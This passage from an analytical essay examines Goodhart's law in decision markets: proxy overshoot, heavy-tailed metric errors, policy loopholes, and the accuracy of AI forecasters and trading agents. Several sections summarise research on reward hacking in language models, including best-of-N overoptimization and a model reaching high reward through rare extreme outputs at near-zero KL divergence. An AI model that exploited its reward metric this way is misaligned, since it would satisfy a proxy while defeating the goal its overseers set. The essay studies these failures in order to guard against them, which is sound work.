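A parabola has a single peak, but other welfare curves may not. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that as a system selects more strongly on a proxy score, the true score either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The paper states this for any bounded, non-negative true score, which is too broad. Suppose a policy is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.5 percent, and 0 otherwise. Picking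 the top scorer from 1, 3, 20 and 100 policies then yields an average true score of 0.205, 0.311, 0.107 and 0.394, so the true score turns twice. A city that sees welfare fall as its forecasts improve therefore can't assume that welfare will keep falling.

### More proposals make overshoot more likely

A longer list contains more extreme proposals, and accurate forecasters find them. The table shows how sharp the bend must be for perfect forecasts to overshoot, and the resulting welfare when c = 0.3.

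| Proposals (N) | Average top score | Perfect forecasts overshoot if c exceeds | Welfare at r = 0.5 | Welfare at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

With c = 0.3 and ten proposals, more accurate forecasts are better for the city. With a thousand proposals, welfare is highest at an accuracy of 0.56, and perfect forecasts lose almost all of the benefit. They lead the city to pick a policy that raises income by about $19,400 on average, close to the $20,000 at which the costs cancel the gain. At an accuracy of 0.5, the city does better with a thousand proposals than with ten, because forecasting errors usually keep it from picking the policies that raise income most.

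*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted a similarly shaped curve to experiments in which an AI system picked the best of a growing number of answers. The true score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selection has moved from an ordinary answer. With perfect forecasts, the welfare formula is roughly e_N·(1 − c·e_N), and e_N, like d, grows slowly with the number of candidates.

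Most trials of decision markets have used short lists of proposals. Optimism's traders ranked 22, and if a single winner were chosen from a list that long, perfect forecasts would overshoot only if c exceeded about 0.33. Optimism funded five projects, which is weaker selection than funding one. Hanson's scheme, which is open to proposals from anyone, would attract many more. If AI programs made proposals easier to write and evaluate, the list would grow as forecasts improved. A longer list would lower the threshold for c, and c itself would rise if the new proposals were also bolder.

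### Discounts on unfamiliar proposals

The analysis so far assumes that traders are equally accurate about every proposal. In practice they will know more about a bus route than about a scheme that no city has tried. Calibrated traders therefore multiply each raw signal by its reliability, r², which discounts the signal about the untried scheme more heavily.

| Proposal | Signal | Reliability | Price | Expected welfare, c = 0.3 |
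|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.77 |
| Extreme, poorly understood | 4 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| Extreme, better understood | 4 | 0.6 | 2.40 | 0.55 |

At a reliability of 0.3, the city adopts the familiar proposal. At 0.6, the same signal doubles the extreme proposal's price, and the city adopts that one instead. The extreme proposal's expected welfare has barely changed, because the higher expected income comes with more of the harms that the metric omits, so the city has given up the better policy. If welfare equalled the metric, the same switch would have raised welfare by more than one unit.

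Holding the signal at 4 while reliability rises ignores that better research will expose some high signals as mistakes. But better research also reveals more of the proposals that really are extreme. Suppose the familiar proposal is priced at 1.35 and competes with 50 unfamiliar ones drawn from the base model's distribution. The chance that at least one of them outbids it is 29% at a reliability of 0.3 and 87% at 0.6. With c = 0.3, every unfamiliar proposal that outbids it at either reliability has lower expected welfare than the familiar one.

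Traders apply the discount for profit, not to protect residents, and it shrinks as their information improves. An institution could add its own discount that doesn't shrink this way. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried something similar on a language model that wrote up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem. A second model scored the answers, and the system chose the one with the highest score. Yu and colleagues trained a third network on typical answers, used its prediction errors to measure how unusual each new answer was, and subtracted a penalty for being unusual from the answer's score.

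Without the penalty, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. With it, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. The penalty also raised the peak, so it did more than restrain the system. On two other sets of problems, for which the network had not been retrained, the penalty still helped, but the system did better when it ignored the scores and chose the most typical answer. The second model's scores were unreliable on those problems, and a city with a metric that poor would have little reason to use it.

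In a decision market, such a penalty would have to target the proxy gap, because traders will not discount an unusual proposal if its effect on income is easy to predict. The city would need to judge for itself how far the proposal is from policies whose effects on health and free time it has already seen. The penalty would also lead the city to reject some excellent unusual proposals.

The traders' discount works only if they know which of their forecasts are unreliable. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) shows that high average accuracy does not guarantee a good choice. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0. A model predicts all of them perfectly except for one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. The model explains 99.5% of the variation, but the candidate it scores highest is worthless. A trader who treated all her signals as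 equally reliable could make the same mistake despite an excellent overall record.

### What it costs to rely on noise

Overshoot is not a good reason for the city to keep its forecasters mediocre, because noise affects good and bad extreme proposals alike. Noise also hides the difference between a harmful policy and a moderately good one, which is why welfare at c = 0.3 falls to 0.54 when accuracy drops to 0.5, and to −0.30 when the city draws lots.

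Where welfare still rises with the score, noise only lowers welfare. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (2026) studied rules that use community members' rankings of entrepreneurs to assign a policy among them. The welfare gain over random assignment grew as the number of people ranking each entrepreneur rose from one to four. The gain was slightly smaller at five, but only 37 entrepreneurs had that many rankers, so the drop may be due to chance.

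Deliberately limiting optimization has a similar drawback. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized flawed rewards in small simulated environments and found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. A rule that stopped the optimization early prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as continuing would reduce the reward under any possible true goal within a set distance of the proxy, even though continuing would still increase it under most of those goals. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested random selection among 75 candidates, weighted toward higher scores, and found only a modest benefit.

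A more basic objection is that overshoot depends on the rule for choosing a policy. The model assumes that the city always adopts the highest price and that nobody with the power to change this knows that the curve bends. A city that knew that c = 0.3 could look for a calibrated price near 1.67 instead. If the list contained one, expected welfare would be

0.83 − 0.3·(1 − r²),

which rises with accuracy all the way, from 0.78 at r = 0.9 to 0.83 at r = 1. More information helps a decision-maker who uses it to pursue the right goal. The city could get the same result by keeping the rule and correcting the metric, so that contracts pay out on M − 0.3M².

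The city also wouldn't need to know the curve exactly. If it stopped counting income gains above $10,000 and chose at random among the proposals that reached this cap, welfare with perfect forecasts would average 0.74 instead of 0.57. If it set the cap too high, at $12,000, welfare would still average about 0.67. A city that thinks c is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 should act as if c were 0.3, because expected welfare depends only on the average value of c. A policy with a metric of 1.67 would then leave residents better off than the status quo under either value of c.

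Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective as the designer sees what the agent does, because limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the value it can produce. In a decision market, that would mean revising the metric after policies have disappointed people. This works only if someone notices that the policies disappointed people because welfare falls at extreme scores, and only if the policies can be reversed.

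### What would reveal a bend

Welfare falls short of the metric even without a bend, so to detect one, the city would have to find that the shortfall grows more than proportionally with the score. In the base model, the shortfall grows in proportion to the score, from 0.4 at a score of 1 to 1.2 at a score of 3. With W = M − 0.3M², it grows from 0.3 to 2.7. To measure the shortfall, the city needs a measure of welfare that is independent of the metric, such as a detailed survey of residents' health, free time and satisfaction. Such a survey may be too slow or expensive to use for every bet but practical for a few dozen policies.

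The number of past policies the city needs to detect the bend depends heavily on how varied they are. In the base model, other influences on welfare have a standard deviation of 0.8. With that value and c = 0.3, about 28 policies as varied as the new proposals would give the city an 80% chance of detecting the bend at the 5% significance level. If past policies were only half as varied, it would need about 450, sixteen times as many. Cities have mostly tried cautious policies, so the second figure is probably closer to their situation.

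Even 28 policies would be enough only if the curve is a parabola. If welfare rises with the metric and falls only in the top few percent of scores, most past policies will give no evidence of the fall. Khalaf and colleagues simulated such a case with 60,000 responses from a language model, reversing the relation between proxy and true score only among the 5% with the highest proxy scores. With about 50 or more candidates to choose from, a suitably softened choice beat the top-scoring pick by about 10%. A random sample of 20 responses would contain, on average, only one from that top 5%. Their method for finding the right amount of softening also requires a sample scored on the true goal.

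Policies chosen for their high scores are therefore the most informative to study. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will guide. The city could try its highest-priced proposals in single districts and survey the residents, but this would miss effects that appear only when the whole city adopts a policy. It would also need many trials. With c = 0.3, welfare is only 0.21 lower at a score of 2.5 than at the peak, and confirming that drop directly would take more than 200 policies at each of the two scores.

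## Rare loopholes and heavy-tailed errors in the metric

Welfare can fall among the highest-scoring policies even when a policy's harms don't rise steadily with its score. The metric may be roughly accurate for nearly every proposal but extremely inaccurate for a few. How much this matters depends on how often very large errors occur and whether traders can foresee them.

### Light and heavy tails

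The tail of a distribution is the part far from its average. Wealth has a heavy tail because a few people own many thousands of times the average, while adult height has a light tail because nobody is twice as tall as the average person. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. In symbols, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

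The normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of the draws that exceed 4 standard deviations also exceed 5. In a power law where P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, 51% of the draws that exceed 4 also exceed 5.

Suppose a proposal scores 8, and its score is the sum of its true value and an independent error. If both are standard normal, a split of 4 and 4 is about 9 million times as likely as a split of 0 and 8. If both follow the power law, a split of 1 and 7 is about 27 times as likely as an even one. Under the power law, a very high score therefore usually has a single extreme cause, which may be the error.

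### When the error has the heavier tail

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the model

M = G + ξ,

where the error ξ is independent of the goal G. They keep only the top fraction α of scores and ask how well M and G still correlate among the proposals that remain. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative.

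If G and ξ are both normal, the correlation between the metric and the goal falls toward zero very slowly as α shrinks. A metric with a correlation of 0.9 across all proposals still has a correlation of 0.54 within the top 1% and 0.36 within the top millionth. The average goal keeps rising as α shrinks, as in the base model.

Power-law errors behave differently. Let G be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the error have a density proportional to x^(−β) above some minimum, with β > 3 so that its variance is finite. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove (leaving out β = 4 for technical reasons) that for small α the correlation is approximately

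−α^(1/(β−1)) / [√12 · (β − 2) · σ],

where σ is the standard deviation of the error. This is negative, and it approaches zero from below. Meanwhile the average goal falls back to what it would be without any selection. With β = 3.5 and a minimum error of 0.1, the overall correlation between M and G is 0.89, and the model gives:

| Proposals scoring above | Share of all proposals | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
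| No threshold | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 6.5% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 730 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1 in 13,000 | 0.55 |

The correlation turns negative because, among proposals that score above 2, the worse ones tend to score higher. A proposal with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 2 to pass that threshold, while one with a goal of 1 needs an error of only 1. Power-law errors that exceed a larger minimum tend to exceed it by a wider margin, so the first proposal's score averages 3.33 and the second's averages 2.67.

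If the goal also follows a power law, the correlation among the top scores approaches 1 when the goal has the thicker tail and turns negative when the error does. The theorem leaves out one case, where the two exponents differ by exactly 2.

Exponential errors are the boundary case between light and heavy tails. With a uniform goal and an exponential error that averages 0.1, the average goal levels off at 0.90 as selection increases. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for any bounded goal with an independent error. The outcome depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. If it falls ever more steeply, as for normal errors, the goal at extreme scores approaches its maximum. If the slope settles at a constant, the goal reaches a plateau above its average. If the slope flattens to zero, as for power-law and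 log-normal errors, the goal returns to its average. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier numerical calculations for log-normal errors, the goal rose, fell and then rose again, though they doubted how reliable the calculations were. The theorem implies that any such second rise must eventually reverse.

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for goals with no upper limit. They write V for the goal and X for an independent error, and they make three assumptions:

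- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that for large x, two independent errors are twice as likely to add up to more than x as a single error is to exceed x.
- The tail of V is thinner than that of X by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero.

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] tends to E[V] as the threshold t rises. If instead P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero, as it does for normal errors, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, this conditional expectation grows without limit.

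The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the bad case, in which the chosen policy is on average no better than one picked at random. It is also no worse, because when the metric's error is independent of a policy's true value, a better policy is always at least as likely to pass the threshold.

Much of their paper concerns language models, which developers often train to score highly while penalizing departures from their original behaviour. The departure is measured by an average called the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score has a heavy tail, a model can reach any average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. With the 1/x³ power law, choosing outcomes above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the average score by about 15, at a divergence of 0.15. Choosing outcomes above a million one time in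 100,000 raises it by the same amount, at a divergence of 0.0003. Similarly, a city that limited how unusual its policies were on average could still, on rare occasions, choose one with an extreme score.

### When the error depends on welfare

Independence is a strong assumption, because the metric may be most wrong about the policies that harm people. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption and redefines the terms. In the benign case, the correlation between metric and goal vanishes among top scores, but the average goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays some distance below its maximum. In the strong case, it falls to its minimum, which is much worse than the negative correlation that El-Mhamdi and Hoang called strong.

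Suppose that goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the goal varies more than the error (a > b), the factor is positive for every possible c, so the case is benign. If the error varies more, a + c can be negative, in which case the goal falls as the metric rises. The metric and the goal would then be negatively correlated across all proposals, so a city that checked a few ordinary policies would probably notice.

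With heavy tails, ordinary policies give no such warning. In the paper's main example, the goal G is exponential with a mean of 1, and the error follows a power law whose large values occur mostly when G is small. Among proposals that score above a threshold m, the expected goal is then about (η/m)^(k−1), where η is the smallest possible error and k sets the thickness of the tail. With η = 1 and k = 3, proposals that score above 10 have an average goal of about 0.01. With k = 4, which gives a thinner tail, the average is about 0.001. If the power-law error were independent of G, the average goal would return to its overall mean of 1.

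El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the metric's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail for worse proposals. As selection on the metric becomes stricter, the average goal value among the top scorers falls without limit.

Even normally distributed errors can do this if their spread depends on welfare. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, and treats the choice as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose half of a city's proposals are good, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1, and half are harmful, with scores that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.5. In a short list, a good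 proposal will probably win. But the top scores of the two groups are equal on average once each group has about 27 members, and in longer lists the harmful group's top score is higher on average. If the harmful group's standard deviation is 1.25 instead, the crossover comes at about 18,000 members each. The paper's simple formula for the crossover is also sensitive to the standard deviation in this way, but it is a first approximation and gives a number that is much too low in both cases.

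Gui and colleagues prove that if welfare is bounded and the spread of normally distributed errors is largest at a single level of welfare, the winner's welfare tends to that level as the list grows. If that level is below average, the city would do better to choose at random. In one of their simulations that failed this way, the score's rank accuracy was still 0.83.

These examples all look like regressional Goodhart, the mildest type in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, because none has a score at which the relation between metric and goal breaks. Yet the winning policy can be no better than average, or even the worst available. A city therefore can't conclude that it faces only mild disappointment just because it is confident that the relation will hold. It also needs to know how heavy the error's tail is and whether large errors tend to occur with harmful policies.

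### How often this happens

The direct evidence comes from reward models, programs that score the output of language models. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of outputs and found scores that looked light-tailed, though one of their tests was ambiguous. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models. Failures in the tail were rare and all occurred in code generation.

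However, those 65 combinations had only 32 answers to each question, so a defect in one answer out of 1,000 would hardly have shown up. Gui and colleagues also prove that if two metrics differ only in their top fraction δ of scores, the expected welfare of the winner among N candidates can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the full range of welfare. Such tests can therefore barely detect the defect until N is around 1/δ.

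El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between a system and the environment it changes might produce heavy tails. They simulated 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content to a user, and scored them with a measure that underestimated how habit-forming the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version that scored highest on it reached only 986 on the true goal, while the best version reached 56,539. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling evidence. A city's policies also change how residents behave, but nobody seems to have measured the tail of the error in a metric like median income.

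Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong case is plausibly the default, because the conditions for a better outcome are narrow. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Their first argument is weak, because not knowing the tail doesn't make a bad tail likely, and the failures in Gui and colleagues' data were uncommon. Their second is stronger, because no sample can show that a metric is safe for lists much longer than the sample. But a city that ranks 100 proposals is unlikely to encounter a defect that affects one in a million.

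### A loophole in one proposal out of a thousand

So far the institution has selected policies directly on the metric, as if it had perfect forecasts. Real traders might foresee a policy's ordinary effects but miss an extraordinary one.

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would redraw the city boundary so that the poorest districts no longer count towards median income. Nobody gets richer, and the excluded districts lose their services. This loophole adds 10 to the metric, in the standard units of the base model, and leaves welfare at −5. For every other proposal, welfare equals the metric. Across all proposals, the correlation between the metric and welfare is 0.89.

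Among 1,000 ordinary proposals the best averages 3.24, so a loophole that traders foresee wins practically whenever there is one on the list. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999^N, or 9.5% for 100 proposals and 63% for 1,000. If traders forecast everything else perfectly too, expected welfare is

0.905 × 2.51 − 0.095 × 5 ≈ 1.8

for 100 proposals, and about −2.0 for 1,000.

The table compares four groups of traders. Noisy traders' prices contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Traders who miss loopholes price a loophole proposal as if the boundary change had no effect.

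| Loopholes | Ordinary effects | Accuracy (r) | Welfare, 100 proposals | Welfare, 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Noisy | 0.67 | 1.77 | 2.28 |
| Missed | Exact | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.23 |
| Foreseen | Noisy | 0.72 | 1.13 | −2.32 |
| Foreseen | Exact | 1.00 | 1.79 | −1.97 |

Removing the noise raises welfare whether or not traders foresee loopholes. It hardly affects how often a loophole wins, because the loophole leads the best ordinary proposal by about 7, and errors of this size rarely reverse such a lead. Noise would need a standard deviation of almost 3 to hide a loophole half the time, and the city would then get only about a third of the possible benefit from ordinary proposals.

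Learning to foresee loopholes lowers welfare. When forecasts are otherwise exact, the loss is 0.7 with 100 proposals and 5.2 with 1,000. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this danger because the harm depends on which errors a forecaster stops making. With 1,000 proposals, traders with an accuracy of 0.72 lead the city to adopt a loophole nearly two-thirds of the time, whereas traders with an accuracy of 0.95 almost never do.

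A new forecaster may improve in both ways at once. With 100 proposals, the two effects nearly cancel, and welfare rises only from 1.77 to 1.79. With 1,000, the combined improvement helps only if fewer than about one in 8,000 proposals is a loophole. Loopholes would be more common if people searched for them and submitted them. If one in 100 proposals were a loophole, a list of 100 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

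Traders do much less damage when they only suspect a loophole than when they know it works. Suppose one proposal in 100 contains a visible trick and one trick in ten works, so that working loopholes are as common as before. Traders who cannot tell which tricks work will add 1 to the price of each proposal containing one, instead of 10. From a list of 1,000 proposals, the city adopts a working loophole about 1.5% of the time. Once traders find out which tricks work, the figure returns to 63%. If they recognise only half of the working loopholes but are certain about those, expected welfare still falls to about zero. Whether AI forecasters can foresee such unusual effects is an empirical question.

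In this example, the city could reject any proposal priced above 5, since honest proposals almost never score that high. But subtler loopholes would get past this rule. One that added 3 to the metric instead of 10 would still win about a third of the time from a list of 1,000 proposals, at an average price of about 4.

### Loopholes that fail on the metric too

Now suppose the contract measures income within the city boundary as it stood when trading began. Redrawing the boundary no longer removes anyone from the income figure, and the loss of services lowers incomes in the excluded districts, so the proposal's metric and welfare are both −5. Traders who believe the proposal's promoters still price it at 10, and from a list of 1,000 proposals the city gets the same expected welfare of −2.0 as before. If traders have read the contract, they price the proposal at −5, the city rejects it, and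 expected welfare is 3.24.

A real list could contain both kinds. If one proposal in 1,000 has a loophole that works and another one in 1,000 has a loophole that fails, expected welfare from a list of 1,000 is:

| Traders | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Overlook both kinds | 3.22 |
| Believe both kinds | −3.89 |
| Know which kind works | −1.97 |

More accurate traders therefore help this city if they replace people who believed every promise, but harm it if they replace people who had never noticed the loopholes.

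## What AI forecasters are accurate at, and what a policy choice needs

So far we have set accuracy to whatever value we liked. Several groups have measured the accuracy of real AI forecasters, mostly on questions about events that don't depend on what the forecaster's client decides. A city needs the answer to a narrower question, which is how much each proposal would change the metric, including proposals unlike anything a city has tried.

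### Scores against people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting contest. Its questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have read the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from time series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Models are compared with 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who answered one round in July 2024.

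Two years later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them. A test for a difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is almost no evidence that they differ. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction sites.

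Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving AI forecasters with human performance measured in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges that its statistical method for linking old and new questions gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, covers four quarterly contests in which a team of the best AI forecasters and a team of professionals answered the same questions. The AI team scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where a score below zero means it did worse than the professionals. Those contests ended in mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field. In Metaculus's Spring 2026 Cup, an AI forecaster came 33rd out of 1,130 people, but also 33rd among the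 54 who had answered most of the questions. The synthesis, completed in May 2026, projected that simple AI forecasters would overtake the professionals around June 2027. A similar projection for ForecastBench had put parity in November 2026, but the institute declared parity four months before that.

### How much comes from the market's own price

For every question from a prediction site, ForecastBench shows contestants the site's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. This is the more worrying detail for a decision market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed 423,396 forecasts to see what the contestants added to that price.

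The scores are Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the due date. That price is a demanding standard because it is ten days newer than the one in the prompts. But even 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than if they had copied the older price. Cassi's system beat the due-date price by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. Neither lead remains statistically significant after a correction for testing 527 entries at once, although Dominus argues that the correction is too harsh for two contestants that other people had already singled out.

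ForecastBench also tests its own plain models with and without access to the market price. On an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the median model scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. A forecaster that simply copied the price would have scored 70.9.

If AI traders replaced the people in a decision market, they would have no human price to read. Models that can't search for news are a pessimistic guide to how accurate those traders would be, because the systems at the top of the leaderboard can search. Still, a city can't use the score an AI forecaster earns alongside a human crowd to judge how accurate the price would be without one.

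The lead Cassi's system has over the superforecasters is also very small for the number of questions behind it. Only 57 of the superforecasters' questions from prediction sites have been resolved. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a blockchain-based forecasting contest for AI agents. The agents' scores in the paper come from a simulation, but its sample-size calculation is still useful. Showing that a forecaster beats the market's Brier score by 0.02 takes about 350 resolved questions, and showing an edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many. By the same rule, an edge of 0.005, roughly Cassi's lead, would take about 5,600.

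A city would gather evidence much more slowly, because only the bets on policies it adopts pay out. If it adopted one policy a month, it would need 29 years to collect 350 results.

### From forecasts to prices

In the earlier models, the relevant accuracy was that of prices. A good forecaster makes a price more accurate only by betting well, and several 2026 studies found that AI agents often don't bet well.

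*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money. Suppose three outcomes have true chances of 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices them at 80, 10 and 10 cents, and the forecaster puts them at 64%, 32% and 4%. Both are badly wrong, the forecaster slightly less so. If she follows the Kelly rule, which makes money grow fastest when the forecast is right, she divides her money in proportion to her forecast and loses 28% of it on average. If she buys or sells each contract in proportion to the gap between her forecast and its price, she makes an expected profit. Gu and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind exists for every reasonable way of scoring forecasts, if the market is liquid enough.

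In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed one agent's archived Polymarket forecasts under five betting rules and found that returns depended heavily on the rule. Staking $10 on every bet that looked favourable lost 10.7%. Staking more where the forecast differed most from the price lost 55.5%. The only rule that made money first discarded doubtful bets and then sized the rest, returning 15.9% on 42 trades. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always answering 50%, so accuracy doesn't explain that profit, and much of it may be luck. The 55.5% loss looks like the optimizer's curse again, because an agent's largest disagreements with the market are disproportionately its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues also describe a live trial, Prediction Arena, in which six leading models each traded $10,000 on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days and lost between 16%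 and 31%.

Markets are also supposed to combine what different people know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether AI agents can do this. Three agents each received private clues and traded a contract that paid 1 or 0. The clues together determined the answer, but an agent could work it out only by inferring what the others knew from their trades. In 1,772 markets in January 2026, the median price of the correct answer was close to 1 in the two easier set-ups, 0.73 in a harder one and 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest. Longer trading, public messages between the agents and instructions to think strategically made no significant difference. People reach their limit at about the same level of complexity as the AI agents.

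In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier ones in the three easier set-ups but no better in the hardest, where their market prices tended to settle near 0.5 rather than close to the wrong answer.

A city that adopts the proposal with the highest price would gain more from that change than the average suggests. Suppose the market estimates whether each proposal will raise income by $2,000, and each of 20 useless proposals has an independent 5% chance of being priced near 1 by mistake. There is then a 64% chance that at least one of them is priced near 1. If useless proposals were priced at 0.5 instead, they would lose to any good proposal that traders understood.

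### Predicting income is different from predicting effects

Most questions in these contests are about what will happen, but a policy choice depends on how outcomes would differ between the options. A forecaster that is excellent at predicting what will happen can still be useless at predicting those differences.

Suppose a city's median income in five years depends on the national economy and on which of 100 proposed policies the city adopts. Changes in the economy affect income with a standard deviation of $4,000. The effects of the policies average zero, with a standard deviation of $1,000.

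| What the forecaster knows | Average squared error ($ thousand, squared) | Average effect of the chosen policy on income |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | $0 |
| The economy only | 1 | $0 |
| The policies' effects only | 16 | +$2,510 |

The forecaster that models the economy accurately eliminates 94% of the squared error but can't tell the proposals apart. The one that models the policies accurately has barely less squared error than an uninformed forecast, yet it picks the best proposal every time. Information that applies equally to all the proposals doesn't change their ranking, just as the error common to all the proposals at Optimism didn't.

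ForecastBench's time-series questions mostly test the economist's kind of knowledge, so a forecaster could score well on them with any value of r, the accuracy across proposals.

### A correct price for the wrong question

A contract on a policy pays only if the city adopts the policy. Its price therefore estimates future income in the cases where the city adopts it, and those cases may differ from the others in ways the policy didn't cause.

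Suppose the council is considering a summer festival. The festival would use money that could have paid for job training, so it would lower median income by $1,000 whether the economy is strong or weak. After trading closes, the council receives a confidential budget estimate, and it is more likely to hold the festival if the estimate is good.

| Economy | Chance | Income without festival | Income with festival | Chance that the council holds it |
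|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | $70,000 | $69,000 | 70% |
| Weak | 50% | $58,000 | $57,000 | 30% |

When the council holds a festival, the economy is probably strong. Income averages $65,400 when there is a festival and $61,600 when there isn't. Perfect forecasters would quote those prices, and a city that took them as advice would conclude that the festival raises income by $3,800.

Nobody could find this mistake in the traders' record, because every contract would pay, on average, what its price implied. More accurate forecasts of the same conditional outcome would only make the city more confident in the wrong ranking.

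The blogger Dynomight has argued since 2022 that this is a fundamental flaw in futarchy, and proposed a thought experiment with two coins to show that letting the market make the decision doesn't fix it. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A day before trading closes, the organiser reveals which kind coin B is. At the close, he flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar for heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

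Before the reveal, A is the better coin. But someone who buys B at 90 cents collects a dollar if B turns out to be the good kind and gets her money back if it doesn't. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, Bolton Bailey ran this market on the prediction site Manifold, where the price of B reached about 90%.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result but attributes it to the order of events. Traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then the decision is made. He says he has warned against that sequence since 1999. The final choice in Bailey's market was still sound, because everyone knew what coin B was by the time the market closed.

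In Dynomight's second version, each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. Since either is equally likely to come first, about 500 out of 1,000 markets would close before the reveal with B in the lead, and B would land heads in 295 of them. In the other 500, the reveal would come first, B would turn out to be the good kind in 295, and those bets would all pay. So 795 bets on B would stand and 590 would pay a dollar, which makes B worth 74 cents against 60 for A. B would be priced above A if its chance of heads were anything above 43%. If the market closed early, a coin with a 43% chance of heads could therefore be chosen over one with a 60% chance, even though the prices were entirely correct.

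Hanson's remedy is to treat every day as a separate decision with three options: flip A, flip B or wait. Waiting would win here because a city that chose after the reveal would get heads almost 84% of the time. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also recommends announcing in advance when the decision will be made and letting officials with inside information trade. He considers serious bias rare, based on diagrams in which he varied how the outcomes of keeping and dismissing a chief executive relate to each other. The diagrams show that the bias needs particular conditions, but not how often real decisions meet them. Manifold's newsletter likewise calls the coin market artificial, and compares it with a contest in which traders chose moves in rock, paper, scissors and beat a single opponent four games to three. A player who chose at random would win such a contest half the time.

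Critics who call futarchy parasitic on the organisation it governs go further than Dynomight and think traders can create the bias on their own. Suppose traders believe that festivals are chosen in good years. A trader with private good news about the economy will then buy the festival contract because she expects it to pay out, and her purchases help make the belief true. The city ends up paying for a festival whose only effect is to signal that the economy is doing well.

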